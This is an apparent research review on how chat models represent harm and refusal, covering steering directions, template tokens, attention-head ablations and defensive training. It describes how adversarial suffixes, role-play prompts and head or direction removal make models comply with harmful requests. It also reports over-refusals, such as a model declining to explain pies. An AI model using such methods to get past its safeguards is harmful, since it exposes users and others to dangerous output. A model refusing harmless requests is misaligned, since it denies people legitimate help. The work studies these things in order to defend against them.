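They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they reach the template tokens. But all three models still refused most of the requests without the template tokens, so these tokens can't be necessary for refusal. A prompt that stops at the end of the request is also unlike the chats in the models' training, and this unfamiliar format could itself lower the refusal rate. The result is a reason to compare the two positions, but it doesn't establish what each one represents.

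### Requests that the model gets wrong

The comparison relies on requests that a model handles wrongly, either by answering a harmful one or by refusing a harmless one. Most of the wrongly refused requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words. For example, Llama-3 refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is an ordinary trade in financial options.

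For each layer l and each of the two positions, Zhao and colleagues averaged the residual stream over refused harmful requests and over accepted harmless ones. They then asked which average a mistaken case resembles more:

$$s^{(l)}(x) = \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\right) - \cos\!\left(x^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accepted harmless}}\right)$$

A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful requests. If a position represents harmfulness, harmful requests should score above zero there even when the model answers them. If it represents refusal, harmful requests that the model answers should score below zero, and harmless requests that the model refuses should score above zero.

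In all three models, the average scores tracked the harmfulness of the request at the last request token and the model's response at the last prompt position. The switch to refusal appeared in early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

However, the accepted harmful requests may differ between the two positions, because Zhao and colleagues looked for them separately. At the last request token, they could use requests that the model accepts only when the template is incomplete. At the last prompt position, they needed another dataset, SORRY-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the usual ones. Some of the contrast could therefore come from the datasets.

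A later experiment measures more directly how often the harm signal persists when the model makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues averaged the score at the last request token over all layers and classified a request as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the share of requests that this rule classified correctly.

| Requests | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0% | 78.5% | 91.6% |
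| Harmful but accepted | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks with an optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks with a prompt template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Successful jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Most unnecessary refusals are of requests that the model represents as harmless, which is good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal signals can diverge. The evidence is much weaker for harmful requests that the model answers. Llama-3 and Qwen2 represented over 40% of these as harmless, and in those cases the models seem more likely to have missed the harm than to have recognised and ignored it. The results may also look slightly better than they should, because Zhao and colleagues added some harder harmful examples to the reference average after finding that this improved classification.

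Fine-tuning separated refusal from harmfulness more clearly. After training on up to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, a model began to answer other harmful requests, but its harm score on them barely changed.

### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues then defined a direction for each concept, using the difference in means at the position where it seemed strongest:

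$$v_{\text{harm}}^{(l)} = \mu_{\text{harmful}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{(l)} \;\;\text{(last request token)}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}}^{(l)} = \mu_{\text{refused}}^{(l)} - \mu_{\text{accepted}}^{(l)} \;\;\text{(last prompt position)}$$

Adding the harmfulness direction to the residual stream at layer 9 made Llama-3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, while adding the refusal direction at layer 11 made it refuse 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal is not always enough to cause refusal.

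The harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, activations on refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those on accepted requests had −0.14. A low cosine shows only that the vectors differ. Both directions still led to refusals, which would happen whether one represented harm and the other a response to harm, or both were imperfect estimates of the same thing.

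### A question that reverses the answer

To separate these possibilities, Zhao and colleagues asked the model "Could this user prompt cause harm?" instead of asking it to carry out the request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A stronger harm judgement should therefore produce an affirmative answer, whereas a push towards refusal should produce a negative one.

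The table compares these predictions with the results in Qwen2. On an unaltered run, the right answer is "No" for the harmless requests and "Certainly" for the harmful ones.

| Request | Intervention | Prediction if the direction represents harm | Prediction if it represents refusal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add harmfulness direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Shift to "Certainly" |
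| Harmless | Add refusal direction | "Certainly" | "No" | Mostly "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shift to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Subtract harmfulness direction | "No" | "Certainly" | Shift to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract refusal direction | "No" | "Certainly" | No shift to "No" |

A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, could not have shown this. On ordinary requests, "harmful" and "refused" are nearly the same label, so a probe trained on one also learns the other. Even on unusual requests that separate the labels, a probe shows only that the information is present, not whether it affects what the model does. Steering tests for an effect by changing the activation, and the reversed question distinguishes the two interpretations because they predict opposite words.

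I think the third row is the most informative. Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request leaves the model's answer at "No", which it would have given anyway. Subtracting the direction makes the model say that a harmless request could cause harm, which makes little sense if the direction represents harm.

The comparison is flawed, though, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question but added the refusal direction to every token, including the template tokens. They did this because adding the refusal direction to the earlier tokens alone had almost no effect. That could mean the direction doesn't represent a harm judgement at those tokens. But adding it near the output may also push the model directly towards "No" and hide any change in its judgement.

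Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test. They extracted a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several neighbouring tokens and always added it to the tokens before the question, so only the source of the direction varied. In Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last request token was the most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly".

### Harmfulness differs by category

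The harmfulness direction is an average over many kinds of harm. On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each risk category in a labelled dataset. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories. The corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89.

These differences affected steering too. On harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting the matching harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to the reversed question every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the requests, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so for 52%. But the adult-content direction worked as well as the matching one. The refusal signal therefore seems to lose some of the detail about what is wrong with a request,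 which fits later evidence that the decision occupies few dimensions at the last prompt position.

### How the angle changes with depth

The separation also depends on the layer, and the two directions are much harder to tell apart in the middle of the network than in the late layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between them peaked around layer 12 of 32 and was lowest in layers 20 to 28.

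This suggests that the two representations may not be wholly separate. Steering worked best in layers 9 and 11 of the closely related Llama-3-Instruct 8B, near the depth where the directions are most alike. Harm and refusal may share much of their representation while the model is forming its decision and separate only afterwards. Cosine similarity alone can't show whether they do, because two similar directions can still have different effects.

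Chua and colleagues also examined what happens during the answer. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 response tokens and defined two more directions:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}} - \bar h_{\text{benign answer}}, \qquad v_{\text{refuse}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful answer}}$$

At layer 12, all four directions, two from the prompt and two from the response, lay close to a single axis. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly perpendicular to the refusal directions. Chua and colleagues report the same structure in five model families. It was also clearest at about the same relative depth in Llama-3.1 70B.

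At layer 27, different types of successful jailbreak had different projections onto the harmfulness and refusal directions. Role-play prompts scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal, while requests disguised as code scored low on both. Prompts from an automatic rewriting method scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal, and the model still complied. A high projection onto the refusal direction at the last prompt position therefore doesn't guarantee a refusal.

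If this separation helps jailbreaks succeed, bringing the signals back together should make a model harder to jailbreak. HARC, the paper's training method, trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average harmful compliance rate over four jailbreak methods from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 15.7% but raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 10.9% to 23.9%, while HARC lowered them to 3.5%. These results support the idea, but HARC also penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless prompts, which ordinary fine-tuning does not, so this penalty may explain part of the difference.

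### Whether position alone explains the difference

Zhao and colleagues' two directions come from different tokens, a word in the user's request and a formatting token. Both directions could represent the same fact about the request and differ only because a transformer represents things differently at these two kinds of token.

The difference in means already removes part of this worry, because anything a position adds equally to every request cancels out. This shared part can be large. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared three chat models with their base versions at the last prompt token. The main direction of change on harmful prompts had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.37 with the refusal direction. Giving both versions the same chat format barely raised the cosine, but also subtracting the average change on benign prompts raised it to between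 0.50 and 0.86. Most of the original mismatch therefore came from a shift that harmful and benign prompts share.

Subtraction doesn't remove differences in how each position represents harm. An attention head transforms whatever it copies, so the same fact could have a different direction at each position. But several results suggest that position isn't the whole explanation. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the directions are similar even though the tokens are just as far apart as at layer 27. At layer 27, directions for the same concept stay aligned between prompt and response. The two response directions are nearly at right angles even though they come from the same span of positions.

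That last comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the average for harmful answers appears in both formulas with opposite signs. Three unrelated averages of equal length would therefore give a cosine of −0.5, not 0. Refusals and harmful answers also contain different words. The reversed question is better evidence because it compares effects on behaviour, and a single fact represented in two ways should not push the answer in opposite directions.

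The evidence does not show that each position holds only one of the two concepts. The models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to comply accepted both harmful and harmless requests, but their activations at the last prompt position still differed between the two. Adding that difference to the activations for other harmless requests still caused refusals, so the position must have retained either some information about harm or a refusal signal too weak to determine the answer.

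### Safety decisions anchored in the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families to find which earlier tokens the last prompt position relies on. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length.

Leong and colleagues first measured how much attention each head pays from the last position to the request and to the template. On harmful requests, a minority of heads in every model shifted their attention strongly towards the template. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, head 21 of layer 17 attended to "tea" in a harmless request about green tea, but to the template word "assistant" in a request about evading plagiarism checks. Attention weights alone don't show that the decision depends on these tokens, so they then used patching.

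Leong and colleagues scored compliance by projecting the final-layer stream at the last position onto the difference between its averages for harmless and harmful requests. This projection separated the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy. They then ran the model on a harmful request, replacing the values that heads read from one region, either the request or the template, with the values from the paired harmless request. They measured the result as a normalised recovery, where 1 means that the harmful prompt now scores like the harmless one. They left the last position unpatched because changing it would affect the score directly. They ranked the heads by their effect when both regions were patched together, then patched more and more of them in that order.

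Patching the template values in a few heads raised the score substantially. Patching the request values in the same heads did little, and in most models a large gap remained as the number of patched heads grew. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the patched part of the template is only four tokens long. Leong and colleagues call this dependence on the template "template-anchored safety alignment", though they don't claim that every chat model has it.

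The compliance score can't separate harm from refusal because it comes from the same harmful-versus-harmless contrast as the refusal direction. But the effect also appeared in generated answers. When Leong and colleagues intervened only on template values, models complied with harmful requests about as often as under established jailbreaks, and the two Llama-3 models did so much more often.

Failed and successful jailbreaks also differed at these tokens. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Leong and colleagues measured how often a probe classified the stream as harmful at each of the last five template positions. For failed attacks, the rate at the final positions started low and rose sharply in the middle layers until it matched the rate for ordinary harmful requests. For successful attacks, it rose only modestly. This is consistent with harm information normally reaching the template in the middle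 layers and a successful attack preventing it from building up.

The template probe from layer 14 could also distinguish harmful from harmless answers during the first 50 response tokens. The harmful answers came from successful jailbreaks, so the probe detected harm even where the model was complying, which is another sign that the template tokens represent more than the decision to refuse. Leong and colleagues used such probes to detect harmful output and then added the harmfulness signal back. Against PAIR, the automatic rewriting method that Chua and colleagues also studied, this cut the harmful compliance rate from 94.3% to 11.9% in Gemma-2-9b-it and from 56.6% to 16.2% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

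### What has to travel between the two positions

Attention heads must carry harm information from the request to the template tokens. Leong and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that much of it reaches the last prompt position in two steps. Some heads move it from the request to early template tokens, and others move it from there to the last prompt position. Arditi and colleagues found their best refusal direction for both Llama-3 models at the early template token that closes the user's turn, which fits this route.

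Researchers study individual heads to find the components that make this transfer. If they look only at writes to the last position, they may find the second group of heads and miss the first. Harm is easiest to read at the last request token, but a head could instead take it directly from an earlier word in the request, such as "burgle". Zhao and colleagues leave the attention link between the last request token and the template to future work.

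Somewhere on the way, the harm signal must also become a refusal signal. One head could do both jobs. If it attends to a token whose stream contains the harmfulness direction, its output-value matrix turns that direction into a new vector at the destination. Ignoring normalisation, the amount that lands on the refusal direction is

$$\hat r^{\top} W_{OV}\, v_{\text{harm}}$$

multiplied by the head's attention to that token. A large positive value would mean that the head can turn harm into refusal as it copies. If the value is small for every head, the conversion could instead take several heads in sequence, or happen in the MLP layers at the template tokens after harm information arrives. Harm could also change where a head attends, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so that the head writes refusal without copying the harmfulness direction at all.

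## Llama-2-7b-chat: heads that can cause refusal and heads whose removal weakens it

Researchers first looked for refusal heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. One search found six heads that can make the model refuse a harmless request, but the model still refused harmful requests when those heads were suppressed. Another search found that altering a single head makes the model answer most harmful requests. These results seem to conflict in large part because the experiments changed the heads in different ways.

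### Six heads that make the model refuse to explain pies

The first published search dates from 2023, when two members of the team that later described the refusal direction wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests. Every request had the form "Tell me how to make a …" and ended in an object such as a bomb or a gun, or else a pie or a teddy bear. The prompts used Llama-2's own template, with no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). Because only the object changes, this design comes close to the name swap in the GPT-2 experiments. The refusal score was equally simple:

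$$\text{score} = z_{\text{Sorry}} - z_{\text{Sure}}$$

At the last prompt position, this score separated the two groups of requests cleanly.

The researchers then ran the model on harmless requests and patched in the residual stream from a harmful run, one layer and position at a time. Predictably, patching an early layer at the object of the request in effect changes "pie" to "bomb", and patching a late layer at the last position directly replaces the model's output. Surprisingly, patching also had a strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at the opening bracket of the tag that closes the user's turn, a token that is the same in every prompt.

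Patching the residual stream at the bracket in layer 9 made the model refuse, but it still treated the request as one about a pie. The bracket seems to carry something like "this is harmful" without identifying the harmful object.

Most of the signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. Six of these heads passed a small threshold when the researchers patched them one at a time. Patching all six together produced only a hesitant refusal. Doubling their outputs made the refusal explicit. In one case, the model declined to explain pies on the grounds that they might promote unhealthy eating habits.

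The doubling weakens the claim that the six heads are sufficient, because at their natural strength they supply only part of what an ordinary refusal needs. Other components probably supply the rest. The six heads also write at a template token rather than at the last prompt position, so other heads must carry the signal onwards, as in the two-step route that Leong and colleagues' patching later suggested.

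The same search across several prompt formats found four refusal heads common to all of them, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. But all the requests concerned dangerous objects, and other kinds of refusal might depend on other heads.

The researchers also suppressed the six heads on harmful requests in two ways, and the model still refused strongly both times. The heads can therefore cause refusal, at least when scaled up, but they are not necessary for it.

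### From heads to a direction

For each of the six heads, the same researchers next computed the difference between its average output on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The six differences were similar, so they averaged them into a single vector. Adding this vector at the bracket made the model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it could stop the model from refusing harmful ones, which suppressing the heads had failed to do, so the vector seemed a better target than the heads.

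The difference would make sense if many heads write along roughly the same direction, because subtracting the shared vector would then offset the contributions of all these heads, while suppressing six heads removes only what those six write.

Arditi and colleagues went further and removed one direction from the residual stream at every layer and position. This blocks every component's contribution along that direction, including those of any backup heads, without requiring anyone to identify the components first. The method worked in all 13 of their models, whereas researchers would have to trace a circuit separately in each. But its success reveals little about how many heads write the direction.

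### Eight heads that write refusal at the last prompt position

Arditi and colleagues returned to individual heads in one experiment, but in Qwen 1.8B Chat rather than Llama-2. They wanted to know how adversarial suffixes prevent refusal. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually one that looks like nonsense, that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with an effective suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controls for the effect of adding any text.

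At the last prompt position, the residual stream pointed strongly along the refusal direction both for the unchanged requests and for requests with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it looked much like the residual stream for harmless requests.

Direct attribution then identified the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend from the last position to the request. The adversarial suffix shifted their attention from the request towards itself, and they wrote much less strongly along the refusal direction. Random suffixes had a much weaker effect on both the heads' attention and their output along that direction.

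The shift in attention probably explains why the heads write more weakly, but the vectors they copy may have changed as well. One test would be to restore the original attention weights with the suffix still in place and see whether refusal returns. The experiment also covers only one suffix in one small model.

It also doesn't show that the eight heads are necessary. Arditi and colleagues ranked the heads using only their writes on harmful requests, so some of the eight may write towards refusal on every prompt, as the MLP did in the made-up example at the start. Testing necessity would require removing heads and measuring what the model does.

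### Altering one head at a time

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ran such a test on Llama-2-7b-chat. For a harmful request q, they altered one head h and measured how much the model's next-token distribution changed:

$$\mathrm{score}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q;\, \theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid q;\, \theta \setminus h)\big)$$

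Here θ is the original model and θ∖h is the model with head h altered. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The model refuses different harmful requests in very similar ways, so Zhou and colleagues reason that if its distribution shifts from the usual one, the model is probably closer to complying.

But the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a change moves the model towards compliance. Suppose a model opens with "I" (as in "I cannot") 90% of the time and "Sorry" 10%. If altering a head reverses these probabilities, the score is about 1.76, although the model refuses as often as before. If instead the model opens with "I" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, and altering a head makes each equally likely, the score is only about 0.37, even though refusal has become much less likely.

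The score is therefore best used to shortlist heads. Scoring the heads took about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for generating a full answer with each head altered in turn. Zhou and colleagues then altered the highest-scoring heads and generated answers of up to 128 tokens.

Altering the top head raised the average rate of compliance with harmful requests, across three collections of such requests, from 0.04 to 0.64. This changed about 0.006% of the model's parameters, while earlier methods changed 3% to 5% to reach comparable rates. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, another chat model built on the same Llama-2 base, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

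These results don't show that one particular head accounts for every refusal, because the top head could differ from request to request. To look for a head that matters across requests, Zhou and colleagues used a second score. They collected the final-layer streams for a whole set of harmful requests and extracted the main patterns of variation by singular value decomposition. The score is the total angle by which altering a head rotates those patterns:

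$$\mathrm{score}(Q, h) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \phi_r$$

where Q is the set of requests and each φ is one of the angles between the original patterns and the altered ones. It has no sign either, but here too the generated answers give a check. Altering the single top head raised harmful compliance by 0.63 on one collection and by 0.58 on another, close to the result with heads chosen request by request. When they altered each of the 1,024 heads separately, only a few had much effect, and the most important one was in layer 2.

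The altered model's scores on five standard language tasks, including reading comprehension and commonsense questions, fell only slightly, so it had not simply stopped working. These tasks are a limited check because a model can choose well between fixed answers and still write poor text.

Zhou and colleagues replaced the attention weights of Llama-2-7b-chat with those of its base model and kept all the other weights. The resulting model refused almost as reliably as the original. Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, which have the same base model, also share many of their top heads. So the heads probably learned to collect the relevant information before chat training, and much of what makes the chat model act on it must lie in the other weights, chiefly those of the MLP layers.

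### Flattening a head is not the same as removing it

The headline result comes from an unusual kind of ablation. Zhou and colleagues flattened the head's attention, so that at position i it gives every position up to i the same weight:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i} \quad \text{for } j \le i$$

The head then adds an unweighted average of what it would copy from each position. They compared this with scaling the head's output to almost nothing, which is close to zero ablation. The table shows the change in Llama-2-7b-chat's compliance with two collections of harmful requests.

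| Choice of heads | Alteration | Collection | 1 head | 3 heads | 5 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same heads for all requests | Flattened attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.63 | +0.72 | +0.66 |
| Same heads for all requests | Flattened attention | JailbreakBench | +0.58 | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Same heads for all requests | Output scaled down | Malicious Instruct | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Same heads for all requests | Output scaled down | JailbreakBench | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
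| Separate heads for each request | Flattened attention | Malicious Instruct | +0.66 | +0.33 | +0.56 |
| Separate heads for each request | Flattened attention | JailbreakBench | +0.62 | +0.39 | +0.52 |
| Separate heads for each request | Output scaled down | Malicious Instruct | +0.07 | +0.32 | +0.28 |
| Separate heads for each request | Output scaled down | JailbreakBench | +0.03 | +0.41 | +0.44 |

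Zhou and colleagues conclude that the important heads work by picking out harmful content. A head with flat attention can no longer do this, so the model misses the harm. They suggest that scaling down a head's output has less effect because redundant parameters in the model preserve the head's influence.

The experiment can't exclude another explanation, that flattening a head's attention damages refusal by adding a new signal rather than by removing the old one. The head still writes output after flattening, and that output may be something later layers almost never receive. For example, in a prompt of 20 tokens, a head might put 95% of its attention on the first token, from which it copies nothing, and spread the other 5% over the remaining tokens. If each of those tokens would contribute a vector of length 1 in the same direction, the head normally writes a vector of length 0.05. With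 flat attention, it writes one of length 0.95, which is 19 times as long. A head in layer 2 would add this vector at every position and pass it to 29 later layers.

Scaling down a head's output is much closer to removing the head than flattening its attention is, and scaling down one head changed harmful compliance by at most 0.07. The flattened-attention result shows that interfering with one head can disrupt refusal, but it is weaker evidence that refusal depends on that head's normal output.

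The comparison is imperfect because the two alterations may affect different heads. Zhou and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each alteration, and the two top-ten lists hardly overlapped. Scaling down the outputs of three heads chosen for each request also had a substantial effect, so small groups may be necessary even where single heads are not. Flattening did not always have the larger effect. In Vicuna, with the same heads altered for all requests, the average increase on Malicious Instruct was 0.11 for flattening and 0.13 for scaling down.

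### Different searches, different layers

Direct attribution finds different heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads by how much they wrote along the refusal direction at the last prompt position, using 50 harmful requests and no system prompt. The top heads were much the same across requests, and four heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked near the top on every request. Most of the other top heads were also in the middle and upper layers, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found their most important heads mainly in early layers.

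The searches disagree about where the important heads are partly because they measure different things.

| Search in Llama-2-7b-chat | Where the top heads lie | What earns a head a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch harmful outputs into a harmless run at the closing tag | Layers 5 to 10 | Pushing the model towards refusal from that token |
| Flatten the attention of one head | Mainly early layers, with the strongest in layer 2 | Any effect on the output, including effects through later components |
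| Project outputs at the last position onto the refusal direction | Mainly middle and upper layers, including 12 and 16 | A large direct write along that direction |

These heads could all belong to one route. Early heads might help process the request, heads in layers 5 to 10 might carry a harm signal to the template, and heads around layers 12 to 16 might bring it to the last prompt position. But none of the three searches tested the links between the groups. Path patching from the earlier heads to the later ones would show whether the links exist.

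Huang and colleagues also tested whether removing heads weakens refusal. They removed the outputs of the top-ranked heads on each request and used Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, to judge the answers. They repeated this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen-7B-Chat and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. In all four models, removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common.

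The examples of harmful answers that Huang and colleagues print come from models with 20 to 50 heads removed, so "a few heads" describes this result loosely. Fifty heads are still a small share of the heads in Llama-2, about 5%. Huang and colleagues do not report results for removing the same number of heads at random, a comparison that would help separate the loss of refusal from general damage to the model.

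The ranking also ignores the sign of each write, so a head that writes against refusal scores as highly as one that writes equally strongly towards it. Like the ranking for Qwen 1.8B, it uses only harmful requests.

Jailbreaks did, however, weaken these heads as a group. Huang and colleagues added up the scores of Llama-2's eight highest-scoring heads for each prompt, and the total was consistently lower for jailbreak prompts than for the original requests. The affected heads varied between attacks. One attack nearly silenced a head in layer 12 while strengthening one in layer 16, although the total still fell. This agrees with what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen 1.8B with a single suffix and extends the pattern to several attacks and larger models.

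### Training that spreads refusal over more heads

If refusal depends on a small set of heads, a developer might make it more robust by spreading it across more heads. Huang and colleagues tried this by applying dropout to whole attention heads. During training on harmful requests, each head in every layer had a 50% chance of being switched off, so the model could not rely on any particular head to refuse.

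For training data, they collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to ordinary instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca. The training loss combined the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_H}\!\left[-\log \pi_{\beta = 0.5}(y \mid x)\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{D_B}\!\left[-\log \pi_{\beta = 0}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here x is an instruction and y is the model's response. D_H contains the harmful instructions, D_B contains the ordinary ones, and β is the share of heads that dropout switches off. Setting α to 0.2 put most of the weight on the ordinary instructions, which were included to preserve the model's general abilities.

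After this training, the percentage of harmful answers rose much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed more heads. They recomputed the refusal direction for each trained model, so they weren't simply reusing the heads found before training. The trained models also resisted jailbreaks better. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after training, under four automated attacks.

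| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.0 → 0.7 | 71.0 → 0 | 80.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 | 81.0 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21.0 | 75.0 → 8.0 | 100 → 4.0 |

The models did not achieve this by refusing everything. On a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, refusals rose from 79.1% to 81.1% in Llama-2 and fell slightly in the other three models. General abilities declined a little in some cases. For example, Llama-2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 23.0% to 21.4%.

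The ablation results are good evidence that dropout training makes refusal depend less on a few heads, but it is less clear that this change made the models robust to jailbreaks. The training also gave each model ten passes over a set of harmful instructions, which could have contributed, and Huang and colleagues report no comparison with the same training without dropout. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning alone gave much of the protection.

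### Models in which no single head is necessary

No single head seems to matter much for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller and newer model. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, removed each of its 336 heads in turn, and the refusal rate never fell. The removals did change the model's next-token logits, so the ablation method was working. Removing a whole middle attention layer also left every refusal in place. Removing the first attention layer, or every attention layer, ended the refusals but made the model produce gibberish.

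This is strong evidence against a single necessary head in that model, but it doesn't show that individual heads contribute nothing. The model already refused all the requests, perhaps by a wide margin. Suppose it refuses whenever its refusal score is above 0, and an ordinary harmful request scores 6. Removing a head that supplies 2 lowers the score to 4, so the model still refuses. Removing three such heads could lower the score to 0 and stop the refusal. Measuring the change in refusal score could therefore reveal a head's contribution even when the number of refusals stays the same.

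A 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' work examined layers instead of heads. It compared three ways of removing refusal directions from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first removed layer 12's direction throughout the model, the second removed a separate direction at each layer, and the third did the same as the second but left layer 12 untouched. The model complied with 97, 97 and 98 of 100 harmful requests, respectively. The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary.

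The intervention can stop refusal while skipping layer 12, but this doesn't show that the other layers could produce refusal without layer 12. The intervention still removes a refusal direction from layer 13 onwards, so whatever layer 12 adds can be removed one layer later. Testing for redundancy would require removing only layer 12's contribution and letting the later layers respond.

The replication shows that a direction can work well in many layers without being equally strong in all of them. The layer 12 direction, used throughout, lowered the model's refusal score to −3.67, while the separate directions lowered it only to about −1. The layer 12 direction is therefore unusually effective, even if intervening at layer 12 itself isn't necessary.

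### Why the results disagree

Newer models may spread refusal over more components, but on this evidence that can't be the main reason the results disagree. The clearest null results do come from models later than Llama-2-7b-chat, which dates from 2023, and behavioural tests in Phi and Gemma models have also found little effect from single heads. But results also conflict within Llama-2-7b-chat, where suppressing six heads had no effect and flattening one head had a large effect. Huang and colleagues also found refusal similarly concentrated in Llama-2 and the newer Qwen2.

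The type of ablation explains more of the difference, because the large single-head effect in Llama-2 depends on flattening. When Zhou and colleagues scaled down a single head's output instead, harmful compliance hardly changed, which is much closer to what Kwon found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The number of heads removed also matters. Removing three at once had a clear effect in some of Zhou and colleagues' tests, and Huang and colleagues removed dozens. These results are compatible with a model in which no single head is indispensable for refusal but a few per cent of the heads together are.

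Self-repair could produce this pattern, since later heads may make up for one missing head but not for 50. None of these studies measured self-repair directly, though they could have by tracking how much each remaining head writes along the refusal direction after an ablation. If those writes grow, later heads are compensating. If they stay the same and the model still refuses, the missing head was not needed to reach the threshold.

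The prompt format also affects the size of the effect. Zhou and colleagues measured the rise from 0.04 to 0.64 using a generic query-and-answer layout, which they chose to compare models on equal terms. This layout omits Llama-2's usual template tokens, which matter for refusal in this model. With the official template and a short system prompt, the unaltered model answered none of the harmful requests, and altering the head raised the rate to just over 0.3, which is still a large effect but only about half the original one.

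A system prompt can supply some protection. Zhou and colleagues gave safety instructions and a few example conversations to two base models without chat training, and the models answered almost no harmful requests. The system prompt also mattered when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2-7b-chat. The model complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. In Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety rules and Qwen's doesn't, but further analysis suggested that the wording alone does not account for the gap.

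System prompts can't explain the conflict over Llama-2's heads, however. Neither the six-head experiment nor the rise to 0.64 involved one.

It is also hard to decide what counts as compliance. Zhou and colleagues searched for phrases typical of refusals and treated answers without them as harmful. To try to exclude broken output, they counted very short or repetitive answers as harmless. This filter mattered when they altered more than about three heads, because the measured compliance rate began to fall as the output turned into nonsense. But a long, varied answer unrelated to the request would still count as compliance.

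Phrase matching can also count a reply as a refusal when it isn't one. The list that Zhou and colleagues used includes "However" and "illegal", both of which can appear in a fully compliant answer. In the Llama-3.1 replication, the few apparent refusals that remained after the intervention were all false matches of this kind. As Huang and colleagues removed more heads from Qwen-7B-Chat, it increasingly replied that it was sorry but didn't understand the request. Such replies made up none of its answers with 50 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. A search for "I'm sorry" would count them as refusals, although the model had probably become confused rather than regained its caution.

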